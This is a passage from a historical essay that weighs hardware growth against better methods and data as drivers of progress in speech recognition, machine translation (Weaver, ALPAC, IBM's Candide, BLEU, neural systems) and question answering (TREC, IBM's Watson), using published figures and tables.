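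This effect could be large, judging by IBM's training figures. In the more advanced kind of training, the recogniser transcribes all the training speech, its guesses are compared with the correct transcripts, and the models are adjusted to make the wrong guesses less likely. IBM's recogniser needed an hour of processor time for each hour of speech, so one round over 2,000 hours took 80-odd days of processor time. Cambridge used six rounds in one of its own versions of the procedure. On 40 processors, the number BBN used when timing its training, six rounds of IBM's procedure would take about 12 days. If processor speed doubled every 18 months, processors in 1998 were 16 times slower, and the same six rounds would have taken more than six months on 40 of them.

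So a laboratory in 1998 could hardly have made full use of the 2004 recordings even if it had had them. This is a serious point in favour of the hardware argument, and the results of the time-limited tests don't refute it. Work on faster searching also shortened training, because a recogniser that ran at 10xRT would have needed over two years of processor time for each round of training.

Data, methods and training compute also reinforced one another, which makes it hard to give each a share of the credit. Cambridge tried its new training method, which penalises wrong phones, on two amounts of speech:

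| Training speech | Standard training | New training |
|---|---|---|
| 68 hours | 46.6% | 43.1% |
| 265 hours | 45.6% | 40.8% |

Training on four times as much speech lowered the error rate by 1.0 percentage points with the standard method and by 2.3 points with the new one, which takes more computing. The extra computing helped only because the researchers had found a way to stop the models from fitting the training recordings too closely. Without that correction, on 68 hours of speech, the new method reduced errors on the training recordings from 41.8 to 28.5 per cent but raised errors on the test to 50.7 per cent.

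Clever programming sometimes achieved what would otherwise have needed many years of hardware growth. IBM wanted its sound models to account for the three phones on either side of each phone. With 45 phones there are 45⁷ possible sequences of seven, about 370 billion, and a network listing them all would fill over 4 terabytes at the 12 bytes IBM used per link. Its engineers built a compact version step by step on a machine with 6 gigabytes of memory. The full network would have needed about 700 times as much memory, which takes 14 years to reach at a doubling every 18 months. The longer context lowered the error rate by 1.6 points.

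*Size matters* (Ellis and Morgan, 1999) is the most direct test of training compute from this period. Ellis and Morgan trained simple neural networks, with a single layer between input and output, to identify the sounds in broadcast news, and varied the training time, the amount of speech and the size of the network. Larger networks trained on more speech made fewer errors, but among the largest systems each doubling of both brought a smaller gain. Doubling both roughly quadruples the number of training operations, since each example passes through a network twice as large. With training time fixed, the best results came from about 25 training examples per adjustable number in the network. The results support the view that more training compute helped, at a declining rate, but they can't show how much extra training compute helped the hidden Markov model systems that won the evaluations.

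To measure what the extra computing contributed, a laboratory would have had to train its 2004 models on a 1998 computing budget, and none of these teams published such a test. The people who built the systems credited both faster hardware and better methods. Saon, Povey and Zweig (2005), in *Anatomy of an Extremely Fast LVCSR Decoder*, attributed accurate real-time recognition to better search algorithms and growing computing power. Evermann and Woodland hoped to reach real-time speed (1xRT) within four years without slowing the rate of improvement in accuracy. They listed six requirements, starting with "much faster computers". The others were better acoustic models, more of them to combine, better language models, faster software and better overall system design.

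Cheaper computing may have been necessary for nearly all the progress, but it was a poor guide to when that progress came. Computing per dollar grew smoothly, while Cambridge's best system made 4 per cent fewer errors in 2001 than the year before and 11 per cent fewer in 2002. BBN and LIMSI cut errors by 23 per cent in 2004, the year laboratories received the new telephone recordings.

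## Machine translation, from Weaver's memorandum to phrase-based systems

In 1990, Brown, Cocke and colleagues at IBM applied the statistical methods of speech recognition to translation in *A Statistical Approach to Machine Translation*. They wrote that early researchers had dropped the idea of statistical translation on theoretical grounds, but that the true obstacles were "the relative impotence of the available computers and the dearth of machine-readable text". They estimated that computers had become 100,000 times faster since 1950.

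Researchers tied translation to hardware more openly than any other ability that Moravec and Kurzweil expected to follow from cheaper computing. IBM published enough detail about its system to check that connection.

### What Weaver and ALPAC expected of computers

The approach that IBM revived came from Warren Weaver, a mathematician who directed the natural sciences division of the Rockefeller Foundation. In July 1949 he sent a memorandum, *Translation* (Weaver, 1949), to about thirty acquaintances. In it he recalled suggesting to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, two years earlier, that a computer might turn scientific articles into inelegant but intelligible English. Wiener objected that simple words such as "get" carry too many meanings. Weaver answered that storing every two-word combination from a 2,000-word vocabulary as if it were a single word would take only four million entries,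 which he thought a modern computer could manage.

Weaver also proposed using neighbouring words to settle the meaning of an ambiguous word. "Fast" can mean rapid or motionless, and a few words on either side usually show which. But he saw that nobody could store every possible phrase of the necessary length, because the number was "horrifying, even to a modern electronic computer". His 2,000-word vocabulary allows 3.2 × 10^16 five-word phrases.

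Weaver also hoped to treat a Chinese book as an English book in code, to exploit the logical structure of language, and to find a universal language underlying all the others. He thought statistical studies of language had to come first, so he more or less took fast computers for granted and saw a lack of knowledge about language as the obstacle. According to MT News International's *Warren Weaver Memorandum, July 1949* (1999), he greatly underestimated how many words are ambiguous, and researchers soon realised that deciphering a message and translating it are different jobs.

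Hardware played a larger part in the optimism of the 1950s. Schwartz's *The History and Promise of Machine Translation* describes a first conference in 1952 where many people expected the new digital computers and denser magnetic storage to bring quick progress. Two years later IBM and Georgetown University demonstrated a program that translated a fixed set of Russian sentences using a small vocabulary and hand-written rules. The press reported it as a triumph, and US government funding followed.

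By the mid-1960s the US government had spent about $20 million on machine translation and related research. Three agencies wanted to know what the money had achieved, so the National Academy of Sciences set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC) under John Pierce of Bell Laboratories. ALPAC (1966) concluded that "there is no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation".

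The committee's evidence about quality included an experiment in which people who read unedited machine translations of Russian physics papers scored 29 per cent lower on comprehension and took 21 per cent longer than people who read human translations. The committee also printed several programs' translations of the same article on space biology. Two of the programs listed wheat, peas and "onion/bow" among the seeds in an experiment, because the Russian word *luk* can mean either. Weaver had hoped to settle this kind of ambiguity from the neighbouring words.

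According to the 1966 ALPAC report, the Air Force's machine translation service spent about $36 on every 1,000 Russian words, excluding overheads and equipment. Correcting the output by hand accounted for 31 per cent of that, assembling the final pages for 40 per cent, and typing the Russian text into the machine for 11 per cent. A computer that ran instantly and for free could therefore have saved at most the remaining 18 per cent. Another government service sold human translations, which experts judged to be better, for $16 per 1,000 English words.

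In a letter that ALPAC published, Victor Yngve, a translation researcher at MIT, was sure that fully automatic translation would come. But it required basic knowledge that nobody had, and how soon anyone would get it was "anybody's guess". He expected rapid advances in computers to make automatic translation affordable once it was possible. This was a cautious hardware forecast, since it covered price but not dates. IBM's 1990 account was bolder, because it implied that a powerful enough computer could extract the missing knowledge from text.

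### How IBM's statistical translator worked

IBM's program imagined that every French sentence had started out as an English one. Given the French sentence *F*, it looked for the English sentence *E* that maximises P(*F* | *E*) × P(*E*). This is the formula of the speech recogniser, with French words in place of sounds, and the program has three parts:

1. The translation model gives P(*F* | *E*), the probability that a translator would produce this French sentence from that English one.
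2. The language model gives P(*E*), the probability of the English sentence by itself.
3. The search looks for the English sentence with the highest product.

To train the first part, the team needed many sentences with their translations. Canadian law requires parliamentary proceedings to appear in English and French, and IBM obtained about 100 million words of the English with the matching French. An algorithm that compared sentence lengths extracted about three million sentence pairs.

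Nobody had marked which French word went with which English word, so the program began by treating every French word in its vocabulary as an equally likely translation of every English word. It used these probabilities to weigh the possible ways of matching the words in each pair of sentences, counted how often words matched, revised the probabilities and repeated the process. After several rounds on 40,000 sentence pairs, it had learned that "the" usually becomes *le* or *la*, and that "hear" almost always becomes *bravo*, because English-speaking members of parliament shout "Hear, hear!" where French-speaking ones shout "Bravo!".

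The correct translation of *Jean n'aime pas le chien* is "John does not love the dog". To score this pair, the translation model multiplies a series of probabilities. "Not" produces two French words with a probability of 0.758, and the most likely are *pas* (0.469) and *ne* (0.460), so it contributes 0.758 × 0.469 × 0.460, or about 0.16. "The" produces one word with a probability of 0.871, and that word is *le* with a probability of 0.610, so it contributes about 0.53. "John", "love" and "dog" each produce one word in the same way, and "does" produces none. The remaining factors cover word positions.

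These figures hardly help to choose between "John does not love the dog" and "John not does love the dog", which contain the same words. That choice depends on the language model, which in 1990 gave each word a probability based on the word before it. Suppose, using invented figures, that "does" follows "John" once in 100 times, "not" follows "does" once in 5, and "love" follows "not" once in 1,000. The product is 2 in a million. For the wrong order, suppose that "not" follows "John" once in 1,000 times, "does" follows "not" once in 5,000, and "love" follows "does" once in 1,000. The product is then 2 in 10 billion, so the model makes the right order 10,000 times more probable.

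The search is the part that most obviously needs a fast machine. Six words can be arranged in 720 orders and ten words in 3.6 million, before the program considers alternative words. IBM's program therefore kept a list of the most promising partial translations and extended only those. In a separate test, the team shuffled the words of 38 English sentences of fewer than 11 words and used a language model to put them back in order. It restored 24 exactly and put 8 more in a different order that kept the meaning. The team left out longer sentences because the number of possible orders grows so fast.

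For its first translation test, the team restricted the program to the 1,000 most common English words in the proceedings and gave it 73 new French sentences. Four of its translations matched the official ones exactly and another 31 were reasonable, so 48 per cent were acceptable. Of the rest, 27 were ungrammatical.

### Were weak computers and scarce text the true obstacles?

Money could have relieved the shortage of text. ALPAC put the cost of typing Russian text into the Air Force's computer at $4.10 per 1,000 words. At that rate, typing in 100 million words of Canadian proceedings in each language would have cost about $820,000, roughly 4 per cent of what the government had spent on machine translation by then. Nobody did it, presumably because almost nobody was trying to learn translation from examples.

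IBM's argument about computing was stronger. *The Candide System for Machine Translation* (Berger, Brown and colleagues, 1994) describes the full system the project had produced by then. The team trained it on 2.2 million sentence pairs, nearly 19 times as many as in the first translation test. Training took about 3,600 processor-hours spread over fifteen workstations, or ten days. If computer speed grew 100,000-fold in forty years, as IBM's team had estimated, it doubled about every 2.4 years. At that rate, fifteen comparable machines from 1966 would have needed more than eighty years for the same job.

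By the same arithmetic, hardware became barely sufficient in about 1981, when a laboratory could have trained Candide by running fifteen machines for a year, provided the machines had enough memory. IBM began its project in the late 1980s. The hardware explanation therefore holds up well for the 1950s and 1960s, but for several years before IBM's project the method was missing.

Computing power still limited Candide. Its basic translation model chose a French word without regard to context, so "run" had the same translation probabilities in "run the program" and "run the race". A more elaborate model used the neighbouring words, much as Weaver had suggested, but it took so much computer time that Candide's builders made it only for the 2,000 most common English words.

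Text was in short supply as well. The language model predicted each word from the two before it. Of the 75 million different three-word sequences in the training text, 54 million appeared only once, too rarely for a reliable estimate, so more text would have helped.

A faster machine running the finished program would have helped much less. Berger and colleagues found that only 5 per cent of Candide's errors came from the search. In the other 95 per cent, the models scored a wrong sentence above the right one. Faster hardware could not fix even all of the search errors, since, as Brown and colleagues pointed out, a better search may find another wrong sentence with a higher score. IBM's speech recognisers had the same weakness ten years later.

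### Candide in the DARPA tests

DARPA funded three translation projects in the early 1990s and tested them against one another and against existing programs. Candide translated French, Pangloss (from a group of universities led by Carnegie Mellon) translated Spanish, and Dragon's Lingstat translated Japanese. *Evaluation of Machine Translation* (White, O'Connell and Carlson, 1993) reports on the first test, held in July 1992 using news articles about company mergers.

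The organisers chose three measures, each scored from 0 to 1. For adequacy, English speakers judged how much of the information in a professional translation the program's version preserved. For fluency, they judged whether each sentence read like good English, without knowing the correct translation. For comprehension, they answered multiple-choice questions about the article.

In the 1992 test, people also used the programs as aids. Working with Candide took 69 per cent as long as translating by hand and produced the best-rated output in the test. Working with Pangloss took 50 per cent longer than translating by hand. The organisers later dropped this part of the test because the results depended too much on the translator's skill and the screen design.

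In the 1993 round, Candide scored higher than Systran, the best-known commercial program, for the fluency of its English (0.58 against 0.54), but lower for adequacy, or how much of the meaning it kept (0.67 against 0.74). People translating by hand scored about 0.84 on both measures.

More commercial programs took part in January 1994. White, O'Connell and O'Mara (1994), in *The ARPA MT Evaluation Methodologies*, give these results for French:

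| | Comprehension | Fluency | Adequacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLT (commercial, best on all three) | 0.851 | 0.554 | 0.786 |
| Candide | 0.781 | 0.524 | 0.638 |
| Lowest score | 0.684 (Systran) | 0.339 (Winger) | 0.548 (French Assistant) |

Candide performed respectably but was not the best system, and it was well behind XLT in preserving meaning. One of the richest computer companies in the world had built it, with far more machine time and text than anyone had in 1966. A forecaster who believed that weak computers had been the main obstacle would have expected it to have a clear lead.

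These tests are a poor basis for a trend line because the organisers kept changing them. In 1992 they had translators put English articles into French, Spanish and Japanese, then had the programs translate them back into English. They dropped this method because a bad result might have been the translator's fault. White and colleagues also report that Pangloss seemed to get worse between 1993 and 1994, but only because of how the organisers had built the earlier test.

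IBM's team broke up before it could find out how far its method would go. By 1994 Peter Brown and Robert Mercer, two of its leading members, had moved to the investment firm Renaissance Technologies. Computing kept getting cheaper, but other groups took until the early 2000s to make statistical translation the standard approach.

### From words to phrases

Translating short phrases instead of single words made the biggest difference. Brown and colleagues had already identified the problem with single words in 1990. French *aller* means "to go", but their model had to derive it from "go" alone and let "to" produce nothing, because several English words could not combine to produce one French word. The model also placed each word independently, so the words of a phrase could end up separated.

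A phrase-based system starts from the same word matches, then collects every short sequence of words that lines up consistently with a sequence in the other language. If *n'aime pas* appears 50 times in the training text and is matched with "does not love" 20 times, the pair gets a probability of 0.4. To translate *Jean n'aime pas le chien*, the program splits the sentence into *Jean*, *n'aime pas* and *le chien*, looks up each piece, and uses the language model to score how well the English pieces fit together. It no longer has to work out where "does" and "not" go, because the stored phrase already has its words in the right order.

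Phrase-based systems use something close to the phrase dictionary that Weaver had found horrifying. Such a dictionary became possible because the program stores only phrases that occur in its training text. In 2003 Philipp Koehn, Franz Och and Daniel Marcu found that phrases longer than three words did little to improve the results. The dictionary still took a lot of memory, so cheaper hardware helped, but for texts of moderate size the idea needed no more computing than laboratories had in the mid-1990s.

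### BLEU, and why scores from different years don't compare

In the DARPA tests, a human judge took about 11 minutes to rate one passage for adequacy and another 4 for fluency. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU, a score that a computer can calculate in seconds by comparing a program's output with one or more human translations.

BLEU counts what share of the single words in the output also appear in the human version, and does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. If those shares are *p*₁ to *p*₄, then

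BLEU = *B* × (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄)^(1/4)

where *B* is 1 unless the output is shorter than the human version. In that case *B* = e^(1 − *r*/*c*), with *r* the length of the human version and *c* the length of the output. Researchers usually multiply the result by 100 and speak of BLEU points. Suppose the human translator wrote "John does not love the dog":

| Output | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | BLEU |
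|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John does not love that dog | 5/6 | 3/5 | 2/4 | 1/3 | 54 |
| John does not love the cat | 5/6 | 4/5 | 3/4 | 2/3 | 76 |

The harmless variation scores much lower than the mistake. Such accidents tend to even out over thousands of sentences, and BLEU is good at showing whether a change to one program has improved it. It is less reliable for comparing different kinds of program, because statistical programs learn to imitate the wording of human translators, while Systran's hand-written rules often produced a correct sentence in other words. Chris Callison-Burch and colleagues at Edinburgh showed in 2006 that BLEU could rank a rule-based program below a statistical one even when human judges preferred the rule-based program.

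NIST ran public translation tests from the early 2000s until 2012, mainly from Arabic and Chinese into English, with BLEU as the main score. Google won both contests in 2005:

| | Arabic to English | Chinese to English |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 51.3 | 35.3 |
| Second place | 46.6 | 30.7 |
| Systran | 10.8 | 14.7 |

The 16-point gap between Google's Arabic and Chinese scores does not measure how much better it understood Arabic, because the scores also depend on the articles, the grammar of each language and the wording of the human translations. The number of human translations matters too, since an output has more chances to match four than one. NIST used new articles each time, so a rise from one year to the next could come from easier text, and a curve of each year's winning scores would be about as misleading as the one for speech recognition. From 2008, NIST also gave participants a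 hidden set of articles that it used again in 2009 and 2012, as the sponsors of speech recognition had done a few years earlier.

### What a doubling of text was worth

Researchers measured how translation improved with more text, using the same program and the same test sentences. Koehn's early experiments with the proceedings of the European Parliament showed a gain of about one BLEU point each time he doubled the translated text. Och, by then at Google, reported in 2005 that doubling the English text behind the language model added about half a point, and his largest experiment added 218 billion words from the web. In 2007 Thorsten Brants and colleagues at Google trained language models on as many as 2 trillion words, and translation scores were still rising.

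The gains were steady but small, at about half a BLEU point for each doubling of English text. At that rate, matching Google's 4.7-point lead over the second-placed Arabic system would take about nine doublings, or roughly 500 times as much text. If the supply of usable text had grown only as fast as computing per dollar, doubling every 18 months, scores would have risen by one BLEU point every three years. In 2014 another group built a language model from 975 billion words of web text and gained between 0.5 and 1.4 points, depending on the language.

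Each doubling of text brought a fairly regular gain in translation quality, as each doubling of speed did in chess. This is the best evidence for the hardware argument in translation, but only some kinds of text grow in step with hardware.

The supply of English text for the language model tracks hardware growth quite closely. The web exists because computers and storage became cheap, and counting the word sequences in a trillion words takes many machines. Google's biggest model held about 300 billion sequences, far too many for one computer's memory, so the engineers had to spread it over many. A 1994 laboratory could not have done this even with the text.

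Translated text exists because the Canadian parliament, the European Union and the United Nations pay people to translate, and better chips do not speed up their work. Doubling the translated text improved translation about twice as much as doubling the English text. The more valuable data therefore grew at a pace set by parliaments and their budgets, not by hardware.

Better methods also brought larger gains. In 2014 Jacob Devlin and colleagues at BBN took a strong system for NIST's 2012 Arabic test and added a fairly simple neural network that used the surrounding Arabic words to help choose each English word. This raised the system's score by 3.0 points. At half a point per doubling of English text, the same gain would have required 64 times as much text. Hardware that doubled every 18 months would have taken nine years to improve that much.

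### Neural translation, and where things stand in 2026

Also in 2014, Ilya Sutskever and colleagues at Google dropped phrases and trained a neural network to read an English sentence and write a French translation. It scored 34.8 on a standard English-to-French test, against 33.3 for a phrase-based system. Training took about ten days on eight graphics processors. In 2016 Google replaced the phrase-based system behind its public translation service with a neural one for some languages. When people compared the two systems' translations of fairly simple sentences, the neural system made 60 per cent fewer errors on average.

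A comparison by Koehn and Rebecca Knowles in 2017 shows what had changed. They trained both kinds of system on different amounts of English text with Spanish translations and scored them on the same test:

| English words in the translated text | Phrase-based | Neural |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 million | 16.4 | 1.6 |
| 24.1 million | 24.7 | 25.7 |
| 385.7 million | 28.4 | 31.1 |

With little training text, the neural system was useless and the phrase-based system was far better. Over the last four doublings of the text, however, the phrase-based system gained 0.9 points per doubling and the neural system about 1.35. The neural system got more out of the same text but needed much more arithmetic. Hardware growth therefore mattered more for translation than it had in the previous twenty years, but a forecaster could not have predicted the date of the change from the hardware curve.

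Machine translation had progressed at two quite different rates on the same hardware, depending on the method. In 2010, when Kurzweil was defending his forecast of translating telephones, no one could have predicted from the price of computing that translation would progress differently over the next four years than over the previous four.

By 2026 large neural networks produce most machine translations, and general-purpose language models, trained mainly to predict text, match or beat programs built only for translation. Phones and earphones translate conversations as people speak. The organisers of WMT, the field's main annual contest, chose harder passages for 2025 because leading systems had become too good at the old ones. Quality is still noticeably lower for languages with little text online, and someone usually has to produce training text for them first.

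## Question answering, from the TREC tests to Watson

A question answering program responds to a question in ordinary language with an answer, whereas a search engine returns a list of documents. There are two good records of how well programs did this before deep learning. The first comes from NIST, which tested competing programs every year from 1999 to 2007. The second comes from IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of an American television quiz in 2011. Its engineers published figures for both its accuracy and the computing it used, which make it possible to separate hardware's effect on Watson's speed from its effect on Watson's answers.

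### The TREC tests

NIST ran its tests as part of the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly evaluation of search technology. Twenty to thirty groups typically entered. They received a set of questions and about a million news articles, and usually had a week to send back answers that their programs had found without human help. In the years covered by the table below, NIST's overall score combined several types of question, but the table gives accuracy only on "factoid" questions, which have a short factual answer, such as the number of calories in a Big Mac.

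Two people judged each answer separately, and a third decided when they disagreed. An answer counted only if it was exact, with no stray words, and came with an article that supported it. If the articles held no answer, the program had to report that. Accuracy was the share of factoid questions the program got right.

| Year | Factoid questions | Best accuracy | Second best | What was new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
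| 2004 | 230 | 77.0% | 64.3% | Questions came in series about one person, organisation or thing |
| 2005 | 362 | 71.3% | 66.6% | Series could also be about events |
| 2007 | 360 | 70.6% | 49.4% | Blogs joined the news articles |

If computing per dollar doubled every 18 months, it grew fourfold from 2004 to 2007, while the best factoid accuracy at TREC fell by more than six percentage points. The accuracy figures are from Voorhees, *Overview of the TREC 2004 Question Answering Track*; Voorhees and Dang, *Overview of the TREC 2005 Question Answering Track*; and Dang, Kelly and Lin, *Overview of the TREC 2007 Question Answering Track*.

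The lower scores in 2005 don't mean the programs got worse. Voorhees and Dang attributed them to a harder task. Luck may also have played a part, since each test had so few questions that the winner's drop from 77.0 to 71.3 per cent is only about one and a half standard errors. Some entrants improved that year, including the National University of Singapore, which went from 62.6 to 66.6 per cent.

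NIST had been making the test harder from the beginning. In 1999 programs could return up to 250 bytes of text, about a paragraph, and the best systems found a correct response to more than two-thirds of the questions, according to NIST's *Overview* of that year's test. Matching words was enough for answers of that length but not for the stricter limit of 50 bytes. By 2007 programs had to find the exact answer, partly in badly written blogs, so that year's score of 70.6 per cent doesn't show that progress had stalled since 1999.

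The definition of a correct answer also changed. Before 2006, a program asked for the president of the United States could answer "Ronald Reagan" if it cited an article from 1987. *Overview of the TREC 2006 Question Answering Track*, by Dang, Lin and Kelly, describes rules that accepted only the most recent answer in the collection, which made the same response wrong.

In the series format, a program also had to work out who or what a later question referred to. A series might follow a question about where Franz Kafka was born with "When was he born?" In 2004 the winning program, from the Language Computer Corporation, got 83.9 per cent of the opening questions right and 74.4 per cent of the later ones. IBM's entry got 43.5 and 26.8 per cent.

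Comparing entrants within one year avoids all these problems, and the differences are large. On the 2004 questions, the winner scored 77.0 per cent, IBM 31.3 per cent and the tenth-placed group 21.3 per cent. Slow computers are unlikely to explain these gaps. The test had 351 questions of all types, so a week allowed nearly half an hour for each. IBM, one of the world's largest computer makers, could surely have found more machines if it had needed them.

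### The quiz and the target

IBM chose the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as its next challenge after Deep Blue. Three contestants see a clue, phrased as a statement, and the first to press a buzzer may respond. A right response earns the clue's dollar value and a wrong one loses it, so contestants have to judge how likely an answer is to be right before giving it.

Ferrucci, Brown and colleagues (2010), in *Building Watson*, measured the share of clues a program chose to attempt and its precision, the proportion of those attempts that were right. Suppose a program would get 40 of 100 clues right if it attempted them all. If it could tell perfectly which answers were right, it could attempt only its surest 50 and still get 40 right, a precision of 80 per cent. If its confidence were unrelated to whether its answers were right, its precision would average 40 per cent however few clues it attempted.

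The target was to answer about 70 per cent of clues with precision above 80 per cent, in three seconds or less. Human winners took 40 to 50 per cent of the clues in a typical game and got 85 to 95 per cent of those right. Ken Jennings, who won 74 games in a row in 2004, answered 62 per cent of the clues on average, with 92 per cent precision. The human figures understate what the players knew, because rivals beat them to the buzzer on some clues they could have answered.

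IBM started with PIQUANT, the program it had been entering at TREC. Four people had worked on it for six years, and it ranked among the top three to five systems there, with an accuracy of about 33 per cent. After four weeks of adaptation to *Jeopardy!*, it got 13 per cent of all clues right, and 47 per cent of the 5 per cent it was most confident about. If all clues had been worth the same, it would have lost money even by answering only those. Carnegie Mellon's open-source program OpenEphyra had answered 45 per cent of one year's TREC questions with the help of a live web search, but it also got less than 15 per cent of *Jeopardy!* clues right. These clues are longer and more playful than TREC questions, and programs tuned to one kind of question did badly on the other.

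### From a clue to an answer

Watson's software, called DeepQA, works through five stages:

1. **Analysing the clue.** The program parses the sentence and looks for the word that gives the type of answer, such as "country" or "maneuver". A sample of 20,000 old clues contained 2,500 different types, and the 200 commonest covered fewer than half of the clues, so nobody could write special rules for them all. The program also breaks up complicated clues. For one about the most northerly of the countries that have no diplomatic relations with the United States, it first has to find the countries and then compare them.
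2. **Generating candidates.** Several search engines look through the stored encyclopedias, news articles and books, and the program takes several hundred possible answers from the results. For 85 per cent of clues the right answer is among the top 250. For the rest, later stages can do little, since they only choose among the candidates they receive. Looking up the answer directly in a database works for fewer than 2 per cent of clues.
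3. **Gathering evidence.** Quick checks cut the list to about 100 candidates. The program then searches again for each one, this time requiring the candidate to appear alongside the words of the clue.
4. **Scoring.** More than 50 separate scorers assess the evidence. One clue read "He was presidentially pardoned on September 8, 1974", and a search found the sentence "Ford pardoned Nixon on Sept. 8, 1974". Scorers that count shared words rate Ford and Nixon almost equally. A scorer that compares grammatical structure prefers Nixon, because he is the one receiving the pardon. Another scorer checks dates, and rules out Thoreau, born in 1817, as a tax collector in 1594.
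5. **Merging.** The program combines candidates that mean the same thing, such as "Abraham Lincoln" and "Honest Abe". It then weighs all the scores and produces a single confidence for each answer. It learns the weights from thousands of old clues whose answers are known.

A clue about the country with which Chile shares its longest border shows why the weighting matters. Simple search favoured Bolivia because newspapers had often reported its border dispute with Chile. The scorers for geography and supporting passages favoured Argentina, and they outweighed the search result.

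### How accuracy improved between 2007 and 2010

David Ferrucci, who led the project, dated eight numbered versions of DeepQA between December 2007 and November 2010 on a chart of precision against share answered. The published figures for particular moments are these:

| Date | System | Result on *Jeopardy!* clues |
|---|---|---|
| Start of project | PIQUANT, adapted | 13% of all clues right |
| Mid-2008 | DeepQA | More than 50% of all clues right |
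| End of 2008 | DeepQA 0.4 | About 70% precision with 70% answered |
| 2010 | DeepQA | About 85% precision with 70% answered |

Out of 100 clues, the late 2008 version would have answered 49 correctly and 21 incorrectly. The 2010 version would have answered about 60 correctly and 10 incorrectly, which meets the precision target.

From the end of 2006, when IBM tested the starting system, to the end of 2008, computing per dollar grew by a factor of 2 to 2.5, depending on whether it doubled every two years or every 18 months. It grew by about the same factor over the next two years. Accuracy improved much less evenly. The team spent much of 2007 adapting PIQUANT and programming methods from the research literature, with no significant effect on its scores. It adopted the DeepQA design in the last quarter of that year, and within months the program was getting about four times as many clues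 right as PIQUANT. Progress after that was steady but slower. In an article for NASA's *ASK Magazine*, Ferrucci explained that the remaining problems were the hardest.

At the end of 2007, the program changed how it used many weak methods together, while the price of computing did not change abruptly. Earlier systems passed a question through one fixed series of steps, so an early mistake about the type of answer was hard to undo. DeepQA kept many interpretations and candidate answers and chose among them at the end.

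Brown, Epstein and colleagues (2013), in *Tools and Methods for Building Watson*, measured what the scorers contributed by switching them off. On 3,508 clues the team had not seen, the complete system got 71.1 per cent right, compared with 50.0 per cent when it had no evidence scorers. Removing any single scorer lowered accuracy by less than one point, because the others made up for its absence, but removing all 16 that checked the type of answer lowered it by nearly five.

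Comparing Watson with and without its scorers is the closest its record comes to a test of how computing power affected accuracy, since examining evidence for a hundred candidates takes a lot of computation. The test is imperfect because switching off a scorer removes a researcher's idea as well as the processor time. Even so, the version without scorers did nearly four times as well as PIQUANT, so at least half of the improvement came from better analysis, search and combination of the results.

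IBM also tested DeepQA on TREC questions. In 2008 it got about 35 per cent right without changes and over 60 per cent after the team spent a few weeks adding TREC components and retraining the weights. When IBM repeated the test in 2010, the scores were 51 and 67 per cent. Both adapted versions easily beat PIQUANT and OpenEphyra on the same kind of question. They did no better than the winners of the TREC contests, although the questions and judging probably differed.

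### What the machine room bought

IBM used 90 servers with a total of 2,880 processor cores for the match. Dow (2011), in *A Hardware & Software Overview*, puts the machine's speed at about 80 trillion operations a second, its memory at 16 terabytes and the retail price of similar servers at roughly $3 million. The text took only about one terabyte, and Watson kept it in memory because reading it from disk would have been too slow.

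Accounts of Watson usually say that it took two hours to answer a question on one core and three seconds on the full machine, a speed-up of 2,400 times. That is about 11.2 doublings, so waiting for single processors to become that much faster would have taken more than 22 years at one doubling every two years.

Two hours, however, was an extreme case. Brown, Epstein and colleagues give 20 to 30 minutes as the average time on a single processor, with a few questions taking nearly two hours. The usual speed-up was then 400 to 600 times, equivalent to 17 or 18 years of doublings. IBM Research (2010) timed the two-hour question on a 2.6 GHz core, while the match machine had 3.55 GHz chips. Allowing for clock speed, 2,880 of the newer cores equal about 3,900 of the older ones, so on a typical question Watson achieved only 10 to 15 per cent of the speed-up that perfect sharing of the work would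 have given. Presumably many cores were waiting for data or for the slowest part of the job.

A gain of 17 years is still impressive. It was possible because Watson could examine each candidate answer independently, so the engineers could spread the work over many cores. Speech recognition programs of the same period, whose parallel parts had to keep exchanging results, gained far less.

The added hardware made the system faster but did not change its answers. At the end of 2008, DeepQA could already answer 70 per cent of questions with 70 per cent precision, and it still ran each question on one processor. IBM only then brought in a team to spread the program over many processors. A slower machine would have given the same answers, but too late for television. A user who could wait half an hour could have had this ability on an ordinary server core before the big machine existed.

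Watson's accuracy depended partly on its speed, because the engineers weighed accuracy against computation when choosing how many search results and candidate answers to keep. With fewer cores, they would have had to keep fewer candidates to meet the three-second limit, and precision would have suffered. Hardware was therefore essential to winning the quiz under its rules.

Watson also came well before its hardware would have fallen to the price of an ordinary computer. If prices halve every 18 months, going from $3 million to $1,000 takes about 11.6 halvings, or 17 years, which points to 2028. As with Deep Blue, IBM got the result early by paying for expensive hardware. The graphics card that sold for $999 in 2025 comes fairly close to Watson in raw arithmetic, though at lower numerical precision, and has a thousandth of its memory.

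### The case for hardware

Ferrucci gave computing a large share of the credit. In 2006 his group studied the project's feasibility and concluded that it should take three to five years, partly because enough computing power was now available. In *Building Watson*, a set of slides that shares the article's title, Ferrucci (2010) listed "Massive Parallelism a Key Enabler" among the project's basic assumptions. Another slide named four technologies that had made the time right: computing power, large volumes of electronic text, partly organised knowledge such as thesauri, and better statistical methods for analysing language.

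Removing one scorer from Watson changed accuracy by less than a point, so a few dozen clues were too few to show whether a new idea helped. With a few thousand, IBM's team could reliably detect a difference of half a point. At 25 minutes a clue, running 3,500 clues takes about 1,450 hours, or two months, on one processor. The company ran these tests on a separate cluster of several hundred servers, which finished each one in a few hours.

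Ferrucci and colleagues reported running more than 5,500 experiments in three years, averaging about 2,000 processor-hours each. The total, 11 million processor-hours, would take ten months on 1,500 cores, roughly the number Ferrucci gave for a test run. If computing per dollar doubled every 18 months, a cluster of the same price in 1997 would have been a hundred times slower, and the same experiments would have taken more than 80 years. The team thought it would probably not even have conceived of many of the experiments without the cluster.

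So it is hard to see how anyone could have built Watson this way in the 1990s, whatever ideas they had. Experimental compute seems to have mattered here as it did in speech recognition. But the evidence doesn't show that hardware determined when Watson was built, because other groups could have bought similar clusters in 2005 and none of them produced a Watson. IBM already had plenty of computing power when PIQUANT was scoring 33 per cent at TREC. In 2007 it added a budget for some two dozen people to work on a single system for four years, a very large stock of past clues with known answers, and a way to combine everyone's contributions.

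### The match, and how people read it

IBM and the producers recorded the contest in January 2011 and broadcast it in February. Watson played two matches against Jennings and Brad Rutter, the show's most successful contestants. IBM's *Watson, ‘Jeopardy!’ champion* gives the final totals as $77,147 for Watson, $24,000 for Jennings and $21,600 for Rutter.

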